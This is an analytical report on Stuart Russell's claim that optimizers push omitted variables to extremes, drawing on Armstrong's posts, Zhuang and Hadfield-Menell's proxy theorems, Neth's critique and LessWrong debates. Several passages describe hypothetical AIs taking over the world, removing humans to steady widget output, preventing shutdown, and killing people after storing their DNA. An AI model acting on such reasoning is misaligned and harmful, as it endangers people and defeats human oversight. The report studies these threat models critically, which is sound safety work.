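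The AI may also mistake incidental features of human behavior for goals. Every successful drive to the airport adds carbon dioxide to the air, so the AI might conclude that people want more carbon dioxide. Armstrong's answer was to include examples of bad drives, which also emit it. A reader of the rocket post asked whether, if pilots spent 10 turns on a paper checklist before moving, the AI would sit still for 10 turns without knowing why. Armstrong said that the next step was to separate noise from performance, and the reader replied that this was a very big problem. Armstrong agreed, but thought that an AI that mistook some human biases for values would waste a lot of effort and still might turn out less badly than it could.

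Armstrong noted that even the rocket's "true" objective favors changes of 3 if the station is far enough away. The penalty for the passenger's death is fixed at 1,000, while the time saved grows with distance and outweighs the penalty beyond about 1.4 million squares. The objective fails here because it gives the passenger's survival too little weight, not because it omits it.

Armstrong's later work, such as his October 2017 post "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever...", suggests less confidence in learning values from behaviour alone. For example, a pilot who takes 12 turns may care about comfort, or may care only about speed and fly badly, and the trips look the same. Armstrong kept the broader aim of getting an AI to handle situations its designers never described. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, he discussed how an AI might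 sensibly extend its concepts to circumstances unlike those in which it learned them.

### The target of 15 widgets

In the 2021 post, Armstrong asked when Russell's claim is true. He thought it was likely to be true when an AI maximizes or minimizes the variables in its objective and this takes them to values we wouldn't normally see. His example is a widget-building AI that chooses among five policies.

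| Policy | Widgets |
|---|---|
| Build them the conventional way | 10 |
| Build them efficiently | 15 |
| Invent new ways of building them | 30 |
| Dominate the world's widget industry | 10,000 |
| Take over the world and optimize the universe for widgets | 10^60 |

An AI that wants as many widgets as possible will take over the world. An AI with a target of 10,000 widgets also benefits from a good deal of control over the world. But if the target is 15, or anything from 20 to 30, ordinary factory work seems to be enough. Armstrong thought this was because an AI gains more from controlling the world when it seeks more unusual values.

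Armstrong reads "extreme" as "unusual", since he counts a total of 10,000 as dangerous even though it is nowhere near the end of the range in his example. Russell's sentence is about the values the omitted variables end up taking, whereas Armstrong starts with the value the stated variable has to reach and asks how much else the AI must control to get it there.

Unusualness is only a rough guide to that. An output of 0 would be very unusual for a working factory, but the AI could achieve it by switching off the power. The commenter jimrandomh had given a better test years earlier, in the discussion under Armstrong's *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015). An AI that just wants to make 100 paperclips, and has a factory, will probably do so in an unsurprising way. One that must keep malaria to at most 100 cases might convert everything it can reach into probes and send them to search other planets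 for the disease. The number is the same, but the second goal requires control over every place where a case might occur.

Armstrong knew that others had already called modest targets unsafe. He recalled Yudkowsky and Bostrom describing an AI that takes over the world and builds cameras to check that it has made exactly 15 widgets. Taylor (2016) had warned more generally that naive attempts to formalize goals such as "cure this disease without doing anything drastic" usually reward unintended behaviour. Some people find the camera stories far-fetched, so Armstrong looked for a simpler argument.

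### Why steadier output scores higher

Let v be the number of widgets, and let the AI's utility be −(v − 15)². This is 0 when v is 15, −1 when v is 14 or 16, and −4 when v is 13 or 17. Breakdowns and other random events make v vary, so the AI chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Write E for the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Multiplying out the square gives

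E[−(v − 15)²] = −E[v²] + 30E[v] − 225.

The variance of v is its average squared distance from its own mean, and equals E[v²] − (E[v])². So −E[v²] can be replaced by −var(v) − (E[v])², which gives

E[−(v − 15)²] = −var(v) − (E[v])² + 30E[v] − 225 = −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

(Armstrong's middle step has 2E[v] where it should have 30E[v], but his final line is correct.)

The AI therefore loses points both for an average other than 15 and for variance. A factory that is equally likely to make 13 or 17 widgets a day averages exactly 15, but it still scores −4 because each outcome misses the target by 2 and the score squares each miss before averaging. The AI can raise its score by making output steadier. Armstrong expected it to aim for a variance far lower than we would normally see, which could lead it to build excess capacity, take control of its suppliers and remove any humans who might get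 in the way. He added that those humans would end up being most of humanity, because few nations would tolerate an AI that limited their power.

In a footnote, he said that this doesn't depend on the square, since any function that peaks at 15 will penalize spread around it. That is right for a single target, but not for the range of 20 to 30 he had also mentioned. If every output in the range scores the same, a factory that always makes between 23 and 27 widgets can't raise its score by making its output steadier.

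An objective can aim at a single number without penalizing variance. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents whose goal is to make the *expected* value of some variable equal a target. If the target is 15, the factory that makes 13 or 17 widgets meets this goal perfectly, but so does a coin toss between 0 and 30. A designer who removes the incentive for control in this way therefore also removes the penalty for large swings.

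### How much control is worth

Suppose that with better maintenance and a stock of spare parts, the factory misses its target only one day in 100, and then by a single widget, as often above as below. The variance falls from 4 to 0.01, and the AI gains 3.99. Since the highest possible score is 0, no further control can gain it more than 0.01, even control of the whole world. By contrast, an AI that maximizes widgets gains almost 10^60 widgets by moving from dominating the industry to taking over the world. So a target of 15 limits the incentive for control but doesn't remove it, and a competent factory manager might achieve nearly all of the possible gain.

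Whether the AI pursues the last 0.01 depends on how heavily its objective penalizes control. Suppose the factory hall has room for 100 spare machines, and each one halves the variance, starting from 4. If the objective has no penalty for machines, an exact optimizer will install all 100, although the last few make almost no difference. If the penalty is 0.01 per machine, it will stop at 8, because the ninth would reduce the variance by less than 0.008.

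However, a drawback matters to the AI only if it lowers the score. Harm to people doesn't, unless someone includes it in the objective or it affects the widgets. The objective −(v − 15)² does account for one risk of taking over the world, that the attempt might fail. If the humans then shut the factory down, output is 0 and the score is −225. An AI that already scores −0.01 should try only if its chance of failure is below 0.01/225, or 1 in 22,500, even if success would make its output perfect. Armstrong's scenario therefore needs an AI that can take over the world with almost no risk of failure. That is a much narrower danger than his conclusion suggests, though it may well be the one he had in mind.

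A reader of the 2021 post suggested that the incentive is larger because another AI, a company or a state with different goals might take over the world first. Almost any goal would therefore include reducing variance somewhat as a subgoal. The reader compared this to a button that gives absolute power to whoever presses it. Most people say they wouldn't press it, but the question changes if Hitler is sitting at the same table and might press it himself.

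In the widget example, a 1 per cent chance that a rival shuts the factory lowers the expected score by about 2.25, far more than the 0.01 at stake in steadier production. If taking over the world were the only way to stop the rival, it would now be worth trying with a chance of failure of up to about 1 per cent. This argument is stronger than Armstrong's, but it isn't really about variance. The rival is just as much of a threat to an AI whose utility is simply the number of widgets, and that AI gains nothing from lower variance if the average stays the same. The argument also assumes there is no milder way to stop the rival, as the reader recognized.

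### Whether this supports Russell's sentence

Armstrong presented the variance argument as the return of the original problem, since the AI again has an incentive to move a variable to a very unusual value. Zero variance is extreme in the mathematical sense as well as unusual, but Russell's claim is about variables that the objective leaves out. The variance of widget output is a property of the stated variable, and the derivation shows that the objective depends on it, so an AI that pushes it toward zero is doing what its objective rewards.

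The argument does connect the objective to omitted variables that seemed unrelated to it. A target of 15 looked like the case of the farm that could use only 6 units of water, where the objective stops rising and the optimizer leaves the rest of the world alone. Once output is uncertain, many omitted variables affect the score again, including suppliers' independence, people's freedom to interfere and empty floor space in the factory hall. The floor space falls to zero when spare machines are free, as Russell's sentence would lead one to expect, but not when they cost 0.01 each. If a single contract with a reliable supplier made output perfectly steady, the variance would reach its extreme of zero while the omitted variables stayed well short of their extremes.

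The other replies to the 2021 post were brief. One reader was 95 per cent sure that the argument was already somewhere in *Superintelligence*, but was glad to have a version that was easier to link to. Another asked why the objective shouldn't include all variables, even if some had fairly low weights in their common ranges. The answer was that nobody yet knows how to express everything we care about in mathematics or code. That is true, but the suggestion deserved more attention. A penalty that is slight within a variable's common range and steep outside it would directly discourage the unusual values that worried Armstrong. Designers would still need a list of the variables to protect, which he had hoped in 2016 to get from watching people drive.

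## A formal version from Russell's research centre

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) comes closest to listing the "fairly general algebraic conditions" that Russell mentioned to Pinker. The paper came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a simple model of a machine with an incomplete objective and prove that, in this model, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible value.

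Their paper doesn't cite the Edge comment. It opens with King Midas, but its references to Russell are to *Human Compatible*, his textbook and technical papers he wrote with others. Russell was closely connected to the work, though. He co-chaired the committee for Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and the paper's acknowledgements mention his advice. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS reviewed the paper in 2020, one referee quoted Russell's sentence as an informal version of the problem, in a report available on NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) review page. NeurIPS accepted the paper partly for "formalizing accepted lore", so at least some specialists already treated the idea as common knowledge, although nobody seems to have proved it.

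The theorems also appear in *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, a supplement to an earlier draft, dated 11 June 2020. Russell's conversation with Pinker took place that month, so Russell may have had the theorems in mind.

### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each *attribute*, or thing people value. People's utility, U, increases with each attribute when the others stay the same. A single limit, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states are feasible. C also increases with every attribute, so more of anything uses up some of the room under the limit. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

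People in the model can change the world only through a robot, and they can't tell it everything they value. They give it a proxy that depends on J of the L attributes and increases with each. The other attributes are called *unmentioned*. L and J correspond to Russell's n and k. The robot moves through feasible states, and given enough time its proxy score approaches the highest it can reach. The model doesn't specify how the robot searches or how long it takes.

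### Why unmentioned attributes fall to the bottom

According to Theorem 1, if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there.

To see why, suppose one of them were still above its bound. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy score, which doesn't depend on it. This would free some room under the limit, which the robot could use to raise one of the attributes in the proxy. The score would then go up, so the original state didn't have the highest possible score and the robot wouldn't have settled in it.

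This extends the reasoning of the river example to any number of attributes. The reasoning doesn't depend on what people want. The robot would treat an attribute that people valued very little in the same way, so Theorem 1 alone doesn't show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this, remarking that the result is unsurprising and that the final state may not be bad.

### The recommender example

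Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four numbers at 100. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

The paper plots what happens but gives no starting values or lower bounds, so the numbers below were calculated for this report. Let each lower bound be zero, and let the system start at (1, 1, 7, 7), with high diversity and well-being. Suppose it raises the first two attributes together and lowers the other two together, always using all the room available.

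| State | Proxy score | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The highest possible total is 20, and the system reaches it before moving on to a lower one. For most of the optimization, people are better off than at the start. The last step raises the proxy score by only 1 per cent but lowers the total by almost 2, so a system that stopped slightly short of its highest proxy score would have done no net harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting optimization as a safeguard, and the example suggests why that might help.

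The number of omitted attributes also matters. From the same start, where the total is 16, a proxy with one attribute leads to a total of 10, and a proxy with three leads to 17.32. With the three-attribute proxy, the omitted attribute still falls to zero, but people end up better off than they were at the start.

The loss is limited because no attribute can go below zero, so the total can't either. Allowing negative values to make the example more alarming would break the model's requirement that any increase in an attribute use up room. Under a limit on squares, raising well-being from −5 to 0 would free room instead. The same proxy would still lead to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), but zero would now be in the middle of the range for diversity and well-being, so both would stay well above their lower bounds.

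### When the loss has no limit

According to Theorem 2, if a certain condition holds and at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually reduce people's utility to or below any chosen level, however low.

The condition is *compactness*. Ignoring the lower bounds, the states that satisfy the limit and give people at least u must form a set that is closed (it includes its edges) and bounded (it fits inside a finite box), for every level u. Roughly, nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without breaking the limit or falling below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the guarantee holds if and only if this condition is met.

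The recommender can't show such a loss, because its limit keeps every attribute between −10 and 10. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophy paper on the same model, gives a better example. It has two features, x and y. Utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. If y can't go below 0, maximizing x gives about 4.25 for both x and utility. If y can go down to −10, x rises only to 4.32, and utility falls to −5.68. With a bound of −100, utility would be about −95.68. Each further unit cut from y frees less room for x than the one before, so the proxy gains almost nothing while utility falls by almost a whole unit each time.

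Neth also gives a case in which compactness fails. The limit is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the optimizer gives up allows another unit of y, which people value twice as much. The optimizer pushes x, the omitted feature, to its lower bound, as Theorem 1 requires, and this gives everyone the highest possible utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write in their introduction that optimizing a fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves people "arbitrarily worse off". But in any particular world the bounds are fixed, and utility can't fall below its value when every attribute is at its bound. The loss is arbitrarily large only if we can first name a level of utility and then choose a bound low enough to reach it. How bad the outcome would be in practice therefore depends on how low the omitted attributes can go, and we can't learn that from a theorem.

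### Holding things still and changing the proxy

One of the two remedies the paper analyses is to make the robot leave unchanged every attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy matches people's utility on the remaining attributes, any increase in the proxy also increases people's utility.

In the recommender example, this is safe but achieves nothing with the original proxy. Diversity and well-being stay at 7 each and use 98 of the 100 available units, and the other two attributes already have the best values that the remaining 2 units allow. The designers would do better to put ad revenue and diversity in the proxy. Those two would move from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, raising the total to 18. A second round with engagement quality and well-being would raise it to 20.

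This is an instance of a general result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an attribute *sensitive* if a little more room for it would add a lot of utility. They prove that if the proxy always consists of the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the rest alone, the process converges to the best possible state. (For this they also assume that returns never increase.)

The other remedy lets unmentioned attributes change, but people update the proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, since the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. The safest policy would be to switch the robot off at once. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an *efficient* robot, which reduces unmentioned attributes only when the proxy benefits and never wastes what this frees. Optimizing a proxy made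 of the most sensitive attributes then improves matters for a while. The designers' original proxy qualifies at (1, 1, 7, 7), where revenue and engagement quality are scarce, but it stops being a good one at (5, 5, 5, 5).

The referee who quoted Russell raised a serious objection to both remedies. Working out which attributes are most sensitive requires knowing people's true utility function, and anyone who knew that could give it to the robot. A robot that tries to hold things still will also resist changes it didn't cause, for example by cutting back a growing tree, a problem noted in *Concrete Problems*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge in the published paper that the remedies would be hard to implement. Their warning rests on weaker assumptions than their remedies do, since Theorem 1 doesn't require anyone to know what people value.

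### How the theorem differs from Russell's sentence

Theorem 1 replaces Russell's "often" with "always", but only under assumptions that settle most of the hard questions. The proxy must keep increasing with each attribute it includes, which excludes the farm that could use only 6 units of water. The robot must also optimize completely, whereas Russell's sentence applies to any system that optimizes at all.

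In the formal version, the optimizer pushes omitted attributes to their minimum, never their maximum, because more of any attribute by definition uses more of a limited resource. Describing Wiener's bottle factory this way requires replacing the growing pile of unsold bottles with the shrinking free space in the warehouse. This is harmless as bookkeeping, but someone has to choose the attributes so that they all compete for the same resource.

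The biggest difference is that the model assumes coupling for every attribute. It therefore excludes the lamp with its own power supply, because the lamp's brightness uses no water. Another referee complained that the assumptions about strict increases were "doing a lot of work", and restated Theorem 1 roughly as the claim that if moving in one direction always makes more of the objective available, an optimizer will go as far as it can in that direction. That is a fair summary. The theorem confirms that coupling leads to extremes, but it gives no evidence about how common coupling is, which we would need to know to judge Russell's "often".

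The coupling must also always be a trade-off, in which less of one attribute allows more of another. But real attributes often help each other, as when the river cooled the farm's pumps. If users leave an unpleasant site, so that ad revenue can't exceed well-being by more than 3, the original proxy leads to about (5.49, 7.98, 0, 2.49). Diversity still falls to zero, but well-being doesn't, because revenue now depends on it. The total is 15.96, almost the same as at the start. A model that rules out such links will make incomplete objectives look more dangerous than they are, and I suspect this matters more in practice than the bounds do.

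Russell said only that the result "may be highly undesirable". Theorem 2 guarantees that it will be, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, a condition Russell didn't mention.

A third referee rejected the whole set-up, arguing that it presupposes a general-purpose AI system, whereas engineers build and test real systems for specific tasks. The model doesn't strictly need general intelligence, as the recommender shows, but it does need a system whose choices can drive every omitted attribute to its minimum, and few present systems can do that.

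### Neth's critique

Neth accepts Theorem 1 and quotes Russell's sentence as the intuition behind an argument based on it. According to this argument, maximizing a proxy drives everything it omits to its lowest possible value, which is bad, so maximizing the proxy is bad. The claim that this outcome is bad needs support, and Neth argues that compactness supports it poorly.

Compactness is too weak to guarantee that people end up worse off. It holds in the example with the limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. If the world starts at (3, 3), maximizing x lowers the total from 6 to 4.25. But if it starts at (2, 2), the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so people gain even though y falls to zero.

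In another way, the compactness condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a floor. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, and maximizing x leads to the same state as before, but compactness no longer holds. Someone who thinks nothing could be worse than human extinction has a utility function with a floor, so Theorem 2 wouldn't apply to them.

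These points count more against using Theorem 2 to explain why proxies fail in general than against the theorem itself. Its guarantee of unlimited loss can't hold where losses have a limit.

Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in the best feasible states, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature is above its bound today, and every feasible state that puts this feature at its bound is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

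The recommender example meets Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance. With either well-being or diversity at zero, the other three attributes could each be 5.77, for a total of 17.32, which is more than the initial total of 16. Yet maximizing the proxy makes people worse off, because diversity and well-being both fall to zero.

To cover this case, it is enough to assume the weaker condition that every feasible state with *all* the unmentioned features at their bounds is worse than today. Neth's argument needs no more than this, since Theorem 1 already implies that all these features fall. But the weaker condition is very close to the conclusion. Given Theorem 1, whether people lose depends on whether they prefer the present to a world with as little as possible of everything the proxy left out. Surely they often would, as in Neth's example of a university department that maximizes its publication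 count and floods journals with variations of the same paper.

Neth also distinguishes the loss compared with the best possible outcome from the loss compared with today. For the recommender, these are 5.86 and 1.86. If finding out what people really value and maximizing that would itself cause a loss of more than 5.86, the designers should use the proxy despite the damage, assuming those are the only two options. If they can also leave the system alone, doing so is better than using the proxy.

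The model covers only proxies that leave something out, as Neth points out, but a proxy can also include every attribute and give them the wrong weights. Suppose the recommender's proxy counts all four attributes but gives the first two ten times the weight of the others. Optimizing this proxy leads to about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), with a total of 15.48. People are worse off than at the start, although the proxy omits nothing and no attribute is at its minimum. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies proxies that increase with every attribute, and gives a condition under which at least one of them leaves people at or below a chosen level of utility.

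Neth's preferred remedy is to maximize a proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires less knowledge than the remedies in the original paper, because people only need to notice whether their lives are improving. Even that can be hard if the damage is delayed or has several possible causes. The recommender's designers would have to stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), even though the score they were measuring could still rise by another 41 per cent.

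Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not appear to have published a reply to Neth as of autumn 2026.

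## The charge that the claim is stated too loosely

Another reader besides Armstrong came to doubt Russell's sentence. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes it and then remarks, "I no longer believe this to be obviously true." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of what people can.) The writer thought that an optimizer would push variables to extremes only if it knew its environment perfectly, and that no real machine will have such knowledge.

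The post's example is a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. It has to consider the whole future of the universe, and there is much it can't know. A plan to use up the solar system might fail because of undiscovered physics, or its power output might attract a hostile intelligence. The writer therefore expected the machine to avoid extreme changes that it couldn't undo. It would first learn and protect itself, and would make paperclips only from resources it could safely spare.

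A commenter replied that none of this counted against Russell, who was relying on "a straightforward claim from optimization theory". The commenter said the post hadn't explained why caution would be the best policy, or considered whether gathering information might itself push variables to extremes. The post's writer called the objection fair. They had searched online and flicked through Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* without finding the claim, and they asked where else to look, but nobody in the thread told them.

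That is a little embarrassing for the commenter, since someone should be able to give a reference for a straightforward piece of theory. But the writer then conceded too much by assuming Russell was right about textbook problems and arguing only that the real world is different.

### Irreversible choices

The writer argued that the optimizer in a textbook problem can set the variables to any values, whatever it tried before, but that some states of the real world are irreversible. If a black hole swallowed the Earth, for example, nobody could undo it.

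A machine searching for a good state can test each one by entering it, or it can build a model and rely on the model's estimate. If many states are traps, entering them is a bad way to learn, and the machine does better to build its model from a few safe trials and keep its later choices open. The writer also suspected that traps are more common at extreme values, but called this the "most handwavy part" of the argument.

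The reservoir program can illustrate when caution is worthwhile. Suppose draining the river is irreversible, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that the river feeds the farm's only well. If it does, draining it leaves the farm permanently without water. The program scores one point for each unit of water the farm receives. Draining the river at once gives 10 points a year if it is safe and none if it isn't, for an average of 9 points a year.

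The program could instead send the farm 5 units for a year while it surveys the ground, then drain the river only if that is safe. This gives 5 points in the first year and an average of 9.5 in each later year. Draining the river at once scores higher over two years, by 18 points to 14.5, but surveying first scores higher over twenty, by 185.5 to 180.

So caution can be the best policy for a program that looks far enough ahead. The writer expected something similar of reinforcement learning systems, and suggested that they are more likely to become cautious with a larger *discount factor*, the number that sets how much weight later rewards get.

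But in nine cases out of ten the river still runs dry, though a year later. The program spares it to protect the farm's water, and stops once the survey shows that this is unnecessary. The writer accepted that the paperclip machine would likewise cover everything in paperclips "eventually". They also accepted that the machine might store human DNA and then treat killing everyone as reversible. Storing the DNA would keep the machine's options open, but not those of the people it killed.

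The commenter's point about information was also good. If the survey required flooding a wetland that the objective omits, the program would flood it. According to another reply, a machine concerned with distant parts of the universe would need a bigger telescope than any that people have built, so it would take a decent share of the Earth's resources and make sure that nobody could shut it down. Someone in the thread also suggested that a curious machine might experiment on people.

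The writer's premise about perfect knowledge is wrong as a general rule. When water leaked on the way to the farm, the program drained the river because the size of the loss was uncertain. Uncertainty can protect an omitted variable or cause it to be used up, depending on what is uncertain.

The problem is also still one of optimization when some steps are irreversible, because a rule that some states have no exit is one more constraint. A program that averages over what it doesn't know is still maximizing something. But the writer was right that results for simple problems don't automatically carry over to this setting. Even the theorem from Russell's research centre assumes that the robot can get as close as it likes to its highest possible score, and it covers neither inescapable states nor uncertainty.

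Another participant wanted to avoid the issue by never building a machine whose objective involved the number of paperclips in the universe. Developers could split work into short tasks, such as finding the best layout for a factory, and have the system forget everything after each one. The participant called this *myopia* and compared it to reliable web services, which keep no memory between requests. A critic doubted that most valuable work can be split this way.

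A short planning horizon would remove an optimizer's incentive for long-term schemes, but also its incentive for caution. The reservoir program drained the river at once when its horizon was only two years.

### Extreme points and extreme values

The commenter could have cited the fundamental theorem of linear programming, as the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does. Its page *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* claims that the best solution to a problem "tends to occur at the extremes" and quotes Russell's sentence in a footnote as support. According to the footnote, the theorem makes this "certain" for a linear function over a convex polygonal region, and something similar tends to hold more widely because many problems resemble that one.

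A linear function changes at a constant rate in each variable, and the region has flat sides and corners. The theorem is that if there is a best choice, at least one corner is a best choice.

This doesn't make Russell's claim certain, even for linear problems. Mathematicians call a corner an *extreme point* of the region, but the variables needn't take extreme values there. When the river cooled the farm's pumps, the best corner left 3 units in the river. The lamp with its own power supply could still have any brightness.

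The footnote would be easier to defend with the word "usually", at least for some linear problems. But the earlier count, which put at least 980 of 1,000 variables at an end of their range, depended on there being only 20 shared limits. With 1,000 or more, the shared limits could determine a corner by themselves, and no variable would have to be at an end of its range.

A better defence of Russell doesn't need linearity. Suppose the farm has two fields, and the harvest from each is the square root of the water it gets. The fields and the river share 10 units. Giving each field 5 units produces the largest total harvest, about 4.47, compared with 3.16 if one field gets all 10. With that even split, the river gets nothing, even though each field's share is in the middle of its range.

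Diminishing returns stop the program from sacrificing one field to the other, because both are in the objective. They don't protect the river, which the objective omits. The program empties the river because more water always improves the harvest, whether the function is curved or straight. The footnote's defense of Russell's claim therefore rests on a theorem that doesn't establish it, when a simpler argument about coupling was available.

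### What counts as extreme

The writer on LessWrong also complained that the phrase about extreme values "isn't very well defined". *If Anyone Builds It* bears this out by using "extreme" in two senses in its answer. In the main text, an extreme case is a situation unlike those in an AI's training, and the book compares this to modern food, most of which would have been extreme by our ancestors' standards. In the footnote, the extremes are the corners of a region. Russell, however, was writing about the values of individual variables, and an AI in a thoroughly unfamiliar situation might still find that a moderate choice is best.

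Whether a value is extreme can also depend on how someone describes the situation, a difficulty this report adds to the writer's complaint. The field that gave its best harvest with 5 units of water was at the centre of its range. If we instead record how far its water is from the ideal amount, the range runs from 0 to 5, and the same field is at 0, one end of the range.

The choice of scale matters as well. Suppose the number of bacteria in a litre of river water can be anything from 1 to 1,000,000, and a program leaves it at 1,000. On an ordinary scale that is very close to the bottom. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number by ten, it is exactly in the middle. (Changing litres to gallons makes no such difference, and the end of a range stays the end on either scale. The trouble arises with values that are merely *near* an end.)

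Defenders of Russell can answer this objection by dropping the word "extreme" and saying instead that an optimizer will give up any amount of an omitted variable for any gain in its objective, however small. This is true of an exact optimizer whatever the units, and it captures what is alarming about the river example. But it leaves open how much the optimizer will actually give up, which depends on how the variables are coupled.

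The writer proposed talking about reversible states instead of extreme ones. This runs into a similar problem, because the universe probably never returns exactly to an earlier state. Someone has to decide which features must be restorable, and the writer admitted that defining this precisely "gets pretty hairy".

### The words "unconstrained" and "often"

Russell's unusual use of "unconstrained" can mislead readers, as the LessWrong exchange illustrates. The writer seems to have read the word in roughly its ordinary sense, describing the textbook setting as a function of N variables with constraints on only some of them.

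Taken literally, Russell's claim fails in that setting, so the writer had conceded the one case that Russell should have had to argue for. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that at an unconstrained minimum, the slope of the objective must be zero in every direction. An omitted variable meets this condition at every value.

The obvious reply is that "remaining" makes his meaning clear. That seems right, and replacing "unconstrained" with "omitted" would fix the sentence.

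Leaving a variable out of an objective implies only indifference to its value, so the claim does not explain why an optimizer would push that variable to an extreme. This is the most serious gap in the wording, and critics have made surprisingly little of it. Zador came closest to raising it with his equation X + Y = 4, though he was objecting to the coffee robot rather than this claim. The best reply is Russell's 2020 explanation to Pinker that pushing the omitted variables improves the score, but this adds a condition that the original lacks.

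None of these critics asked which cases "often" covers, so this objection is also this report's addition. The word could refer to most mathematical functions, most problems that engineers solve, or most plans open to a superintelligent machine, and the claim could hold for some of these but not others. Someone could generate a million random linear problems and count how many omitted variables end up at their limits, but the result would be very weak evidence about AI.

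Russell's defenders might answer that how often an omitted variable is pushed to an extreme hardly matters, because people care about so many things. Suppose an objective omits 100 things we value, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being pushed to an extreme. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is pushed to an extreme is over 99 per cent. If half of those pushes were in a direction people liked, the chance of at least one bad result would still be about 92 per cent.

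This is a strong reply, and it explains why a claim qualified by "often" can still support real worry. Its weak point is the assumption that the risks are independent. If the machine isn't powerful enough to affect most of these things, or one safeguard covers all of them, the overall chance could be close to 5 per cent.

### Whether the claim applies to trained systems

Russell's sentence is about a system that is optimizing a function. Developers train most modern AI systems by adjusting the many numbers in a neural network, called *parameters*, to reduce its *loss*, a measure of error. Training is optimization, but the network it produces may not be optimizing anything.

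One online critic objected that intuitions from classical optimization are poor guides to deep learning, and that the claim about extreme values is "largely false for deep learning systems", whose parameters mostly stay moderate in size. In one mathematical treatment, the average change in each parameter during training shrinks to zero as the network gets wider.

The critic rightly called this example mostly irrelevant. The parameters are not omitted variables, because the loss depends on them. Small changes in parameters can also add up to a large change in what the network does. If an output is the sum of a million parameters, each multiplied by 0.001, then raising every parameter by 0.001 raises the output by 1.

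When a network is trained, the omitted variables are its behaviour in situations absent from its training. Consider a model with a single parameter, a, which answers any number t with a × t. Its developers train it on t = 1, where the right answer is 2, so a becomes 2. At t = 100 the model will now answer 200, whether or not anyone wants that. The answer at 100 is an omitted variable, and training has determined it completely through the shared parameter. But that answer is a by-product of fitting the answer at t = 1, and nothing in training pushed it to be as large or as small as possible.

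The more typical problem with trained systems may be that they behave in ways nobody chose, without any pressure toward an extreme. The damage could be just as bad, but Russell's claim wouldn't explain it.

The critic's stronger evidence concerned GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text. Training heavily optimized GPT-3 to reduce its loss, yet GPT-3 doesn't act to keep its loss low. If asked to choose its own training material, it wouldn't pick whatever was easiest to predict. The critic compared this with people, whose brains learn partly by reducing prediction errors, but who don't sit in dark rooms all day to avoid surprises.

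This is good evidence that a trained system needn't pursue the objective it was trained on, but much weaker evidence about whether it pursues some other objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the term *mesa-optimization* for cases where a trained network is itself an optimizer. In such a case, Russell's claim would apply to whatever the network was optimizing, which might not be the loss. GPT-3 is also an old example. Developers now commonly train language models further with rewards for completing tasks, which more strongly encourages the models to search for whatever works.

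Even in training, the choice of objective matters. The simulated recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained for long-term engagement moved its users' preferences a long way, because doing so raised its score. Imitation is a harder case for Russell. If a system's objective is to be indistinguishable from a person, the objective covers anything that would give the system away, so it omits far fewer variables. Some researchers conclude that an advanced imitator should be safe, since a system that took over the world and let humanity die out would be imitating people very badly. That is plausible if the system still imitates people well when it is in a position to take over, but its training examples can't include such situations.

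A system that isn't an optimizer can also become part of one, because choosing the highest-scoring of its outputs is a form of optimization. Suppose a language model has a 0.1 per cent chance of writing a misleading answer on each attempt, and a scoring program gives misleading answers the highest marks. If the developers generate 1,000 answers and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that it is misleading is 63 per cent. With 5,000 answers it is over 99 per cent, although the model hasn't changed.

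In *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, another LessWrong discussion, participants disagreed over how worrying this is. They debated whether an AI's safeguards have to withstand a deliberate search for their weaknesses. One participant thought they don't, and gave ChatGPT as an example. People had found many ways to make it misbehave, but it didn't look for them itself, so users who weren't trying to break it were mostly unaffected. Another answered that the search could come from "the system itself", or from the procedure that produced it.

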